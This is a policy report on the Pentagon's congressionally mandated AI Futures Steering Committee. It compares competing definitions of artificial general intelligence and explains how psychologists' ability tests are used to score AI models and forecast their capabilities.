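# Defining artificial general intelligence and forecasting agentic AI across time horizons

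## What the US Congress asked the Pentagon to forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human performance across most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which humans to compare it with, which tasks to include and how well it must perform them. There is no agreed test for AGI or agreed date for its arrival, but governments have begun to plan for it and for the more independent AI systems that may lead to it. In the clearest case, the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) ordered the Department of Defense (the Pentagon) in December 2025 to form a committee of senior leaders to analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of advanced AI "across multiple time horizons".

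The NDAA, or National Defense Authorization Act, is the yearly law that sets policy for the US armed forces. It is one of the few bills Congress treats as certain to pass, so lawmakers attach a good deal to it: Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026. The House passed it by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, and President Trump signed it on December 18, 2025. (Since an executive order of September 2025 the department has also gone by the name Department of War, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains. Section 1535 keeps the older name.)

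*S. 2604* (Rounds, 2025), a more sharply focused bill, first proposed the committee as an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with five duties. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* traces the final text to one section of the Senate's defence bill and one of the House's. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that wrote it, helped to shape both sections. In the final text, Congress renamed the committee the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, dropped the definition of AGI, and replaced a request to analyse the technology's "current trajectory" with a request to forecast it.

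### The committee, its duties and its deadlines

The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. They are the department's second-ranking civilian and the country's second-ranking military officer. The other eleven named members are the seconds-in-command of the five services and of the National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who runs the Pentagon's AI office. The Secretary can add people from the military departments, innovation centres and elsewhere in the Pentagon.

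Congress reserved no seat for a professional forecaster, an outside AI researcher, or the Under Secretary for Policy. The last omission is odd because that official is normally one of three who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts.

The committee has six duties:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that now exist, AGI included, and for limiting their risks;
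- analyse the forecasted trajectory of the models and supporting technologies that could lead to AGI;
- assess where adversaries of the United States are heading with AI in technology, operations and doctrine, and whether they are pursuing AGI;
- work out how advanced AI inside the Pentagon's own networks would affect operations and future commanders;
- develop a strategy for adoption and oversight, with guardrails, ways for humans to override the AI, estimates of money and staff, and measurable goals;
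- analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop options for defending against it.

Only the two duties about trajectories explicitly require forecasting. The other duties depend on those forecasts, because nobody can write a sensible policy for systems that do not yet exist without some idea of what those systems will do and roughly when.

The Secretary had until April 1, 2026 to set up the committee. The Deputy Secretary must send Congress a report by January 31, 2027, and publish all of it except any classified annex. The committee must meet at least once every three months until its authority expires on December 31, 2027.

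### What is known of its work

As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or that its members had met. They do not treat this as a bad sign in itself, because the act does not require the department to announce either event.

Two other official documents from the same months mention neither the committee nor AGI. In the first, *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley described the department's AI work to a House subcommittee in May 2026. Stanley is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer and so a member of the committee by law. The second is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on June 5. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and 120 days to revise its buying procedures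 so that it can adopt the most advanced models quickly.

On March 3, 2026, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to the Secretary and asked for a staff-level briefing on the committee within 60 days. The full letter appears in his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Banks recalled that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had surprised much of the national security community the year before, and he suggested six areas of study, all about China. Several are forecasting questions, including how well the United States can predict Chinese models' capabilities before their release, and whether AI could become so good at AI research that progress speeds up sharply, and whether that could give one side a lasting lead. Banks also asked how the Pentagon would detect AI development in secret data centres, and how an adversary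 might sabotage American AI projects.

Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, so it would have to answer such questions with borrowed resources. Basumallik and colleagues note that, depending on when it first convened, it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. They see a real chance that busy principals will send subordinates with narrower remits, who will draft something that satisfies Congress and leave the hard disagreements for later. In their hopeful scenario, the deadline and public report force the department to think about AGI when it otherwise would not, and the committee spends its remaining eleven months putting the findings to use. Because Congress asked for no deliverable in that period, Basumallik and colleagues expect lawmakers will need letters and hearings to keep the work going.

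The Pentagon's record with a smaller AI body partly supports the worry. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), federal auditors found that the department's Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The office responsible for the council had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. This is only a loose parallel because the council had no charter setting how often it should meet, whereas Congress wrote a meeting schedule into Section 1535.

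*Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) contrasts the act's more cautious provisions with the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend.) The department may well therefore assign its best people to fielding AI now rather than to estimating what AI will do in 2035. Because the committee has so few meetings and no analysts of its own, it will probably have to collect other people's forecasts, which makes it more important to know what those forecasts measure.

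### What the committee has to follow

Congress named six technologies for the trajectory analysis and added a seventh entry for anything else the committee thinks appropriate.

The list begins with AI models, "including frontier and world models". An AI model here is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training on large amounts of data, rather than from handwritten rules. The systems behind chatbots are familiar examples. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so the label shifts to newer systems over time. A world model predicts how an environment will change, including in response to an action, so a machine can use one to test a move before making it. The Pentagon defines "model" more broadly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites a department instruction that defines a model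 as any physical, mathematical or logical representation of a system or process, which would include a wooden model aircraft in a wind tunnel.

Congress does not define "agentic algorithms", the next item, but the phrase presumably covers the methods behind AI agents. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on the results, with little human direction. A chatbot asked about a software fault will write an explanation, while an agent will open the files, change the code, run the tests, read the error messages and try again.

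Neuromorphic computing uses hardware that imitates nerve cells, typically by passing brief pulses between many small units that store and process information in the same place. Congress uses "cognitive science applications" to mean applying findings about human thinking, such as those on memory or attention, to the design of AI. The last two named entries are infrastructure (in practice, data centres, networks and the electricity to run them) and new designs for computer chips.

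These items fall into three groups. Chips and power stations are inputs, and an analyst can more or less count them because someone has to order and build them well in advance. Neuromorphic computing is a speculative attempt to build a different kind of machine. Models and agents are the product, and someone has to test them to find out what they can do.

Testers usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, to compare a model with other models or with people. A simple benchmark might have 500 mathematics problems with known solutions, and the score is the percentage a model gets right. Benchmarks are convenient for forecasters, who can extend the trend in scores over time. But they only measure performance on the test, and a model's mathematics score may be a poor predictor of whether it can plan a convoy's fuel when half the reports from the field are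 wrong.

### Forecasts, and two kinds of time horizon

A forecast here means a set of probabilities over possible dates or outcomes. For example, a useful forecast of when an AI agent will be able to run a warship's supply office without help might give a 15% chance by the end of 2028, 50% by 2033 and 80% by 2045, with the remaining 20% for later or never (these numbers are invented). Giving only the date 2033 would leave out the most useful information. A navy might want to prepare for the 15% chance that the change comes within about two years, and it would be unwise to close its supply school while there is a 20% chance that the change comes after 2045 or never.

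A trajectory forecast repeats the exercise for successive levels of capability. For example, the agent first drafts orders for a clerk to check, then handles routine orders alone, then runs the office. This seems the most sensible reading of what Congress wants. A letter published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks makes a similar point, saying that nobody knows whether progress will be rapid or slow and advising the Pentagon to prepare for a variety of possibilities.

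Forecasts of this kind are hard to judge from one outcome. If the supply agent arrives in 2028, a forecaster who gave it a 15% chance was not necessarily wrong. A fair check is whether, across many forecasts, events given a 15% chance happen about 15% of the time. Unless Congress extends the committee, it will not exist long enough to check this, because its authority ends eleven months after its report is due and most of the dates it must consider are later than that.

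The phrase "time horizons" has two different meanings in writing about AI. Congress is using the older one, a planning horizon, which is how far ahead a forecast or plan looks. For example, Stanley notes that the Pentagon has been used to waiting three to five years for new computing infrastructure. An official who orders a data centre in 2027 on that schedule has to predict what AI will need in 2030 to 2032, which is a planning horizon of three to five years.

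AI researchers also use "time horizon" for a measure of how much an agent can do, which is better called its task horizon. This is the length of task that the agent completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If an agent succeeds at half of the tasks that take a good programmer two hours, its 50% task horizon is two hours, even if it takes only five minutes on each. Its 80% task horizon will be shorter, perhaps half an hour.

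A single question can involve both meanings. An example is "What is the chance that, within five years, agents will complete a week's staff work four times out of five?" The planning horizon is five years, and the task horizon is one week at an 80% success rate. A reader who confuses the two could easily take a "one-week time horizon" to mean that something will happen within a week.

### What the request leaves open

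The natural format for the trajectory analysis is a table, with capabilities down the side, years along the top and a probability in each cell.

The forecast has to include AGI, but Congress did not define it. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* therefore used IBM's definition, under which AGI can match or exceed human abilities "across any task". That is a much higher bar than matching them across most tasks, so the same evidence will give a later date. Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed that the Pentagon write its own definitions of several tiers of AGI, which would add entries to the forecast. Official vocabulary has meanwhile become less stable. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that in October 2026 the president told the federal government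 to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The rows for agents are no easier. Stanley reports that the Pentagon has deployed over 60,000 AI agents, and gives as examples looking things up in the US Code and offering guidance on the law of armed conflict, where the agents are replacing manuals. Some of the 60,000 may pursue a goal over many steps, but it is not obvious that a program answering questions about a rulebook does. An officer who counts them all will conclude that agentic AI has already arrived. Forecasters lack a standard for how independent a system must be, and over how long a task, to count as an agent.

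Congress asked for forecasts over "multiple time horizons" but did not specify any. A two-year forecast would suit someone buying software, and a fifteen-year one would suit someone designing a ship.

Even a finished table would not show which cells matter to a commander. To judge that, the officer needs a notion of military relevance, the point at which a capability changes what armed forces can do or must defend against. A capability can reach that point without being AGI. The table's AGI row would not show the effects of the Pentagon's Maven system, for example, which began in 2017 with the narrow job of picking out objects in drone video. According to Stanley, Maven and a companion data platform helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 campaign against Iran and cut the time needed to coordinate targeting from weeks to hours.

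## Human-level cognition as a definition

Filling in the AGI row of the committee's table requires deciding what would count as AGI. Two forecasters could both accept the usual definition, that AGI at least equals humans at most or all cognitive tasks, and still give dates many years apart. The definition leaves open which humans the machine must match, at which tasks, what "match" means, and whether the machine must have shown the ability or only have the potential for it.

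### Four choices inside one phrase

The reference human is the person or group that the machine has to match. It could be a median adult, a well-educated adult or a top expert, and their abilities differ enormously in any skill that most people never learn. The median American adult speaks no Pashto, so a program that translates it badly far outperforms that person but is no use to a battalion that relies on a professional interpreter. Some people would use "human-level" even for a machine that equalled the best specialist in every field, although nobody is an expert in everything and such a machine would be well beyond any human who has ever lived.

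A definition of AGI can cover all tasks, most tasks, tasks that someone would pay for, or only cognitive tasks. Requiring all tasks is simple but strict, because a single failure anywhere postpones AGI. Requiring most tasks is more forgiving but needs a list of tasks and a way of counting them. Suppose an agent can do 36 of the 40 distinct tasks in a warship's supply office, but the other four, such as counting crates on the pier or persuading a chief engineer to give up a spare pump, fill half of the staff's hours. The agent can do 90% of the tasks but only 50% of the work, measured in hours. The boundary of "cognitive" is also unclear. Landing a helicopter on a pitching deck takes both judgement and physical skill, so anyone who excludes physical tasks has to decide whether to count it.

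The definition also depends on what counts as matching a human. It can mean reaching the same average score, making mistakes as rarely and as predictably, or doing the job as cheaply and as fast. Average scores are the easiest to measure but can be badly misleading. Suppose two programs each identify 90% of ships correctly from photographs. One confuses only two classes of frigate, so an officer can have a person check those frigates and trust the rest. The other makes its mistakes at random, so the officer has to check everything. Cost and speed matter as well. A program that equals a senior analyst but costs $10,000 an hour will replace hardly anyone, and no ship's captain would accept that a program matches a human if it needs a day to determine whether a radar track is a missile.

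Finally, a definition can count either performance demonstrated in tests or potential. Potential might mean an ability that an existing system has but that nobody has yet drawn out with the right instructions and tools, an ability the system could acquire with more training, or one that its successors may have. On the loosest of these readings, almost any promising research programme qualifies. However, requiring that the system already be doing most people's jobs would be a mistake, because employers, courts and security officers act slowly, and AGI would then be dated to years after the ability existed.

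Combining three reference humans, four ranges of tasks, three standards and two kinds of evidence gives 72 definitions that could all pass for "AI that matches humans", even before considering different ways to count tasks.

### Definitions built around work

The earliest definition in *AGI*, a briefing by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, comes from Mark Gubrud, who wrote about nanotechnology and international security in 1997. He described AI that would equal or outdo the human brain "in complexity and speed", that could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that people could use in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where they would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples included running a mine or a factory, piloting an aircraft, analysing intelligence and planning a battle.

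Gubrud compares the machine with whoever does the job now, whether a sergeant or a general. His standard is whether people could use the machine in that person's place. This presumably includes cost, speed and reliability, since no commander would accept a substitute that was much worse on any of them. For the Pentagon, this is arguably still the most useful of the classic definitions. Its weakness is the comparison with the brain's complexity, which is hard to measure and irrelevant to someone who only needs a machine that can plan a battle. "Essentially any phase" also sets a very high bar, so forecasts using this definition will give a late date for AGI.

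OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Requiring "most" rather than "essentially any" makes this definition easier to meet, but requiring systems to outperform humans rather than match them makes it harder. The charter doesn't specify which humans, or limit the work to cognitive tasks. Read literally, it would also require systems to outperform many builders, nurses and cooks, so AGI would depend on robots that can do physical work.

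OpenAI's charter also makes autonomy part of the definition, so an air force that required an officer to approve every step would never have AGI in that sense, however good the underlying model was. Economic value is also an odd measure for armed forces, whose main purpose is to prevent wars. A staff officer's salary puts a price on the work, but it is a poor guide to the harm a mistake could do.

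METR also lists definitions by economic effect, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world GDP. These are easy to check, but they depend on customers, competitors and regulators as well as on what the system can do. For example, an army could own a system that planned campaigns better than any general without changing any company's profits.

In its own work, METR reserves the term for AI that automates nearly all non-physical work to an expert's standard, including complex projects that last for months. The requirement to handle long projects excludes a system that performs brilliantly for an afternoon but can no longer keep track of its work by the following week. Someone relying on average test scores could easily miss that weakness.

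### A definition that needs no human

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did without the reference human altogether. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ

The pieces are easier than they look.

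- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. A chess program counts, and so does a thermostat.
- μ is an environment, a program that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could in principle run, provided that the total reward cannot exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over any element of chance. It lies between 0 and 1.
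- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. Noughts and crosses has a short program, while a faithful simulation of a busy harbour has a very long one.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Every extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. The weights also shrink fast enough that the infinite sum never exceeds 1.
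- Υ(π), the result, is the agent's universal intelligence.

For example, if there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that earns the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others scores 0.25. A generalist that earns 60% of the reward in all three scores 0.6 × (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.03125), or about 0.244. The specialist scores slightly higher, though most people wouldn't call it generally intelligent. With infinitely many environments, no single one would normally have so much weight, and an agent would have to do fairly well in a great many of them to score highly.

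The qualifier "normally" is needed because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that a sufficiently perverse choice of language can push an agent's score close to the top or the bottom of the scale. Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, for a machine or a person, because no program can compute K for every environment.

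The formula is still a useful contrast. It covers every possible task, requires no human comparison, and depends only on expected reward. It ignores computing time, so an agent that thinks for a thousand years over each move is not penalized. Forecasters can do little with it because it sets no threshold at which an agent becomes "general". Nobody can mark human level on the scale either, because nobody knows a human's score.

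### Levels instead of a line

Legg, by then at Google DeepMind, returned to the problem in *Levels of AGI* (2023), written with first author Meredith Ringel Morris and six other researchers. *Levels of AGI* again compares AI with humans, and it replaces the single threshold with a grid.

One side of the grid is depth, or how well a system performs, which has five levels. The lowest, "Emerging", means about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" means the 90th percentile of skilled adults, the next level means the 99th percentile, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. The other side is breadth. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A chess program that beats every human is therefore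 superhuman and narrow, and a chatbot that handles a wide range of tasks at a beginner's level is emerging and general.

To reach a level on the grid, a system must perform at that level on most tasks, not all, so a Competent AGI can be superhuman at a few things. The DeepMind researchers classify a system by what it can do in tests, whether or not anyone has deployed it, because deployment also depends on laws and social acceptance.

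"Levels of AGI" puts autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from AI as a tool, through consultant and collaborator, to an agent acting by itself. A very capable model can rank low on that scale because its owners prefer to limit its autonomy. This seems a clear improvement on OpenAI's charter, at least for armed forces, where an officer decides how much freedom to give a model and other people decide how capable it should be.

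According to METR, the DeepMind researchers rated systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini as "Emerging AGI". That rating is about three years old and is no guide to the models of late 2026. The grid is still useful because forecasters can give a separate date for each level. The word "most" is again a problem, because without an agreed list of tasks, two testers can put the same model on different levels.

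### What lawmakers wrote

Rounds took the common definition and made it looser. His Senate bill of July 2025 defined AGI as systems with the "potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems designed for specific tasks in defined domains. The definition doesn't specify which humans to compare against, and it sets no standard for reliability, cost or speed. It depends most on the word "potential", which Rounds left unexplained. If the word covers what a model could do after more training, a forecaster in July 2025 could have argued that existing chatbots already qualified, and the committee would have been studying the future of a technology that already existed. If it covers only the abilities of a finished system, AGI arrives later, by however long the training takes.

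After dropping that definition, the U.S. Congress used "artificial general intelligence" four times in Section 1535. The definitions subsection covers only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem".

The committee's first duty concerns systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, whether or not they reach AGI. This compares new systems with the best current ones rather than with humans, which is sensible for planning. But Congress did not specify the date of the comparison. If "existing" means existing in December 2025, many systems may qualify by the time the committee reports, but if it means existing whenever the law is read, no system that exists can ever qualify.

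For "artificial intelligence", Congress pointed to section 238(g) of the defence act for fiscal year 2019. That text gives five overlapping descriptions, and a system needs to fit only one:

- a system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learns from experience and improves when exposed to data;
- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, thought, communication or physical action;
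- a system designed to think or act like a human;
- a set of techniques, machine learning among them, designed to approximate a cognitive task;
- a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or a robot that pursues goals.

An ordinary spam filter meets the definition in section 238(g) because it learns from data. Three of the definition's five descriptions depend on what the designer intended, so a failed attempt at a thinking machine legally counts as AI. In Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, defends this breadth as a way to cover techniques not yet invented in 2018. He also points out that Congress set no thresholds for "significant" human oversight or for how closely a technique must approximate a cognitive task. These features are not faults if the aim is to distinguish AI from other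 equipment, such as trucks, but the definition cannot distinguish AGI from a spam filter.

Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, took the opposite approach in June 2026. His amendment defines AGI as systems that "match or exceed human expert performance across a wide variety of domains", including six that it names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear applications; cyber offence; model autonomy; persuasion; research and development; and self-improvement. The definition compares systems with human experts, and "performance" suggests that it concerns demonstrated ability. The named domains are roughly those in which a model could seriously harm a government, and they resemble the lists of dangerous capabilities that AI companies test for. Logistics, medicine and map reading are not named, but the amendment introduces its list with "including", so they could still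 count.

Two of the six domains, "model autonomy" and self-improvement, fit the formula badly. Human experts in cyber offence are easy to find and test against, but it is much less clear who the human expert in model autonomy is. For self-improvement, the natural comparison would be a researcher at an AI company, but then the domain overlaps heavily with research and development.

Harrigan wanted the Pentagon to define tiers of AGI, which would guide what the intelligence agencies collect, what the department buys and how the country competes over advanced AI. The same amendment would set up an "AGI Preparedness Initiative", a database that includes estimates of when Chinese military AI programmes will reach given capabilities, and a course for every general and admiral on AGI's projected trajectory.

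The amendment got further than Rounds's definition did in its year, though it is not law. The House Rules Committee allowed it onto the floor as No. 153 and did not mark its text as revised, so the definition was presumably still in it. On July 22, 2026, the House adopted it by voice vote in a package of 54 amendments, with at most 40 minutes of debate for the whole package. The one-line summary in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* describes the amendment as tracking Chinese AI and preparing to counter adversaries' AI. It does not mention AGI, although the amendment's text in the Congressional Record (2026) opens with AGI preparedness.

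The House passed the whole bill the same day by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate's version had already stalled on July 14, when a vote to move towards debating it failed. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). In early December senators were still trying to remove other provisions, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. Negotiators could easily drop Harrigan's definition, as they dropped Rounds's the year before.

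Harrigan's amendment inserts a new subsection into section 238 and moves the existing definition of AI from (g) to (h). If the amendment survives, section 1535 would still refer to 238(g), which would no longer contain that definition. This would cause minor confusion, but lawyers would no doubt work out what Congress meant.

### A machine that proves theorems and fails puzzles

A hypothetical language model, here called the prover, shows how much these definitions differ. It proves theorems that mathematicians had left open and does most text-based desk work about as well as the median professional. But it fails visual puzzles that most ten-year-olds can solve, such as finding which of three tangled cables leads to the socket. This mix of abilities, some far above human level and others below it, is called a jagged profile.

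| Definition | Reference human | Tasks | Standard and evidence | Is the prover AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Whoever does the job now | Essentially any phase of industry or war | People could use it in place of a human | No |
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | None | Every computable environment | Expected reward | It gets a score, but there is no threshold |
| OpenAI, 2018 | Unspecified | Most economically valuable work | Outperforms humans, with high autonomy | Probably not |
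| Google DeepMind, 2023 | Skilled adults, by percentile | Wide range of non-physical tasks | Five levels, judged by ability under test | Yes, probably at "Competent" |
| METR | Expert | Vast majority of non-physical work | Automates it, months-long projects included | No |
| Rounds, 2025 | Unspecified | Most cognitive tasks | Potential to match or exceed | Probably yes |
| U.S. Congress, 2025 | None given | None given | None given | No answer |
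| Harrigan, 2026 | Expert | Wide variety of domains, six of them named | Performance that matches or exceeds | No, unless its other skills improve |

The puzzles decide whether the prover counts as AGI only under Gubrud's definition, because an army needs to be able to trace cables, and under the IBM definition quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), which requires AGI to match human cognitive abilities at any task. Under the other definitions, the result depends on the prover's ordinary desk work. It falls short of METR's definition because it works at the level of a median professional rather than an expert, and of OpenAI's because it equals people but does not outperform them. It would meet Harrigan's definition if its hacking, biology and other abilities on his list improved to expert standard, even if it still could not trace a cable.

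More surprisingly, proving the theorems does not make the prover AGI under any of these definitions. The prover gets a superhuman rating for mathematics in the narrow column of DeepMind's grid, and some credit for research and development on Harrigan's list. Yet many people would announce that AGI had arrived if a system proved a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

The prover sees the picture in each puzzle but draws the wrong conclusion from it, which suggests a gap in how it reasons about space. The same gap might show up when it has to picture a convoy on a mountain road from a written report. One could object that the puzzles should not count, because a blind mathematician cannot solve them on paper either and clearly has general intelligence. That comparison is not quite fair, since the mathematician never receives the picture and could probably trace the cables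 by hand if someone built them out of string.

Whether the gap matters also depends on what counts as part of the system. If the prover can pass the picture to a separate vision program, the two together may solve every puzzle. Human experts use calculators and maps, so it would be odd to ban tools for machines. But if the tester allows any tool, the test also measures what human engineers have built. None of the definitions in the table specifies which tools are allowed, so a forecaster has to do that separately.

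The verdicts for Rounds and DeepMind are also uncertain because of the counting problem. Desk work on text makes up most of the thinking an office worker is paid to do, but it may not be most of human cognition, a large share of which goes into seeing and moving around. Researchers who score machines on the components of human intelligence, as psychologists do for people, make that trade-off explicit by giving each component a weight.

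### What a forecaster gains and loses without a definition

Leaving AGI undefined has some advantages. The committee can choose a definition that suits the Pentagon and change it if the technology develops differently than expected. Congress's record suggests that definitions age quickly. Dalton notes that section 238(g), which is only eight years old, predates the current generation of language models. The vagueness also does little legal harm. Section 1535 does not release money, grant a power or impose a ban when AGI arrives, so nobody has a reason to dispute whether it has. This would change if the Pentagon started basing purchases on Harrigan's tiers.

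Using different definitions does more harm to the forecast itself. Suppose three analysts agree about the technology. Each would give a 10% chance that by the end of 2030 a machine will match humans at any task, a 40% chance that one will match them at most cognitive tasks, and a 55% chance that one will reach expert level in Harrigan's domains (the numbers are invented). The committee asks each of them for the chance of "AGI by 2030". Each uses a different definition, so they answer 10%, 40% and 55%. The committee reports the average, 35%, and says that experts are deeply divided, although the three analysts agree on the chance of each outcome and none of them would give 35% for any of the three.

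Without a written definition of AGI, readers can't tell why forecasts change. If analysts predict AGI in 2040 one year and in 2032 the next, AI may have improved faster than expected, or the analysts may have adopted a less demanding definition. Comparisons between countries have the same problem. From the same evidence about the same laboratories, one analyst could conclude that China is not pursuing AGI and another that it obviously is.

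Competition for funding may also distort how the term is used. Dalton warns that the breadth of section 238(g) invites "AI washing", in which people label conventional software as AI to win funds or prestige. Leaving AGI undefined invites similar claims, since almost any programme office can say it is working on a technology that "could enable" AGI.

The sensible remedy is to forecast several definitions at once, specifying the reference human, tasks, standard and evidence for each, though others would rather drop the term altogether. Comparing these forecasts also gives the committee a simple way to check its numbers. If every system that meets one definition must also meet another, the stricter definition cannot have a higher probability by any given date than the looser one. Matching experts at any task implies matching them at most tasks, so a table that gives 20% for "any" and 15% for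 "most" by 2030 contains a mistake. DeepMind's levels are nested in this way if testers use the same list of tasks throughout, because a system at the Expert level also meets the Competent standard. OpenAI's definition and Harrigan's are not nested. A system could excel at hacking and biology but be poor at most paid work, or the reverse, so either definition could be met first.

Harrigan's tiers would move the Pentagon closer to such a table. But his amendment calls for an "internal" set of definitions. If the Pentagon did not publish them, outside forecasters could not write questions based on them, and the public could not check any date the Pentagon gave for AGI.

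## Scoring machines against human abilities

Psychologists have spent more than a century dividing human intelligence into separate abilities and writing tests for each. Giving machines the same tests makes "human-level cognition" measurable, so forecasters can predict when machines will reach a given score instead of arguing about what the phrase means. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) is the best-known attempt to do this. Its 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped build the theory behind the scoring, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for doubting big claims about AI.

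### The theory of human abilities

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC, is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It grew out of Charles Spearman's 1904 finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at puzzles about shapes, although the tasks have little in common. Spearman explained this with a single general ability, now known as g. On a typical set of tests, g accounts for 40 to 60% of the differences between people, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

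Researchers look for the remaining abilities with factor analysis. They give many tests to many people, calculate how closely scores on each pair of tests correlate, and look for a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that would produce the pattern. If scores on five memory tests rise and fall together more than g can explain, the researchers add a memory factor. Cattell and Horn separated reasoning about unfamiliar problems from acquired knowledge. Carroll surveyed many such studies and arranged the abilities in three layers. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the layers as g at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. McGrew combined the two schemes and listed 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch.

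Since about 2000, the publishers of nearly all major one-to-one intelligence tests have built on CHC. Psychologists still disagree about what g is. Hardly anyone disputes that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but some theorists deny that any single thing in the head causes this. In their view, scores correlate because different tests draw on overlapping samples of many small mental processes, or because abilities help each other to develop.

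### Ten domains with ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They test AI on tasks drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. They group the abilities in CHC into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, and an AI must score 100% to count as AGI. They leave out touch and movement because they want to measure mental ability, not the quality of a robot's sensors and motors.

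The table shows one example of a test from each domain, with the points that two OpenAI models earned out of ten.

| Domain | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
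| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that cannot fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
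| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain contains narrower tests, each worth a certain number of points. In reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction two, working out what other people know two, and planning and adaptation one each. In the adaptation test, the machine sorts cards by an unstated rule and is told only whether each choice was right. GPT-5 earned every reasoning point except the adaptation point and two of the four induction points.

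Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples rather than providing an automatic test. Graders are expected to use the best tests available at the time and to rephrase questions in case a company has trained its model on the originals. This should help the definition stay useful for longer, since a fixed set of questions soon leaks into training data. However, two careful graders can give the same model different scores, which makes it harder to rule on whether a forecast event has happened.

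Long-term memory storage is the largest gap in the table. Besides recalling the address, a model might have to summarise the end of a novel draft it saw yesterday, or format a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week. Both models scored zero on every part. Training had fixed their internal parameters, and nothing a user said afterwards changed them.

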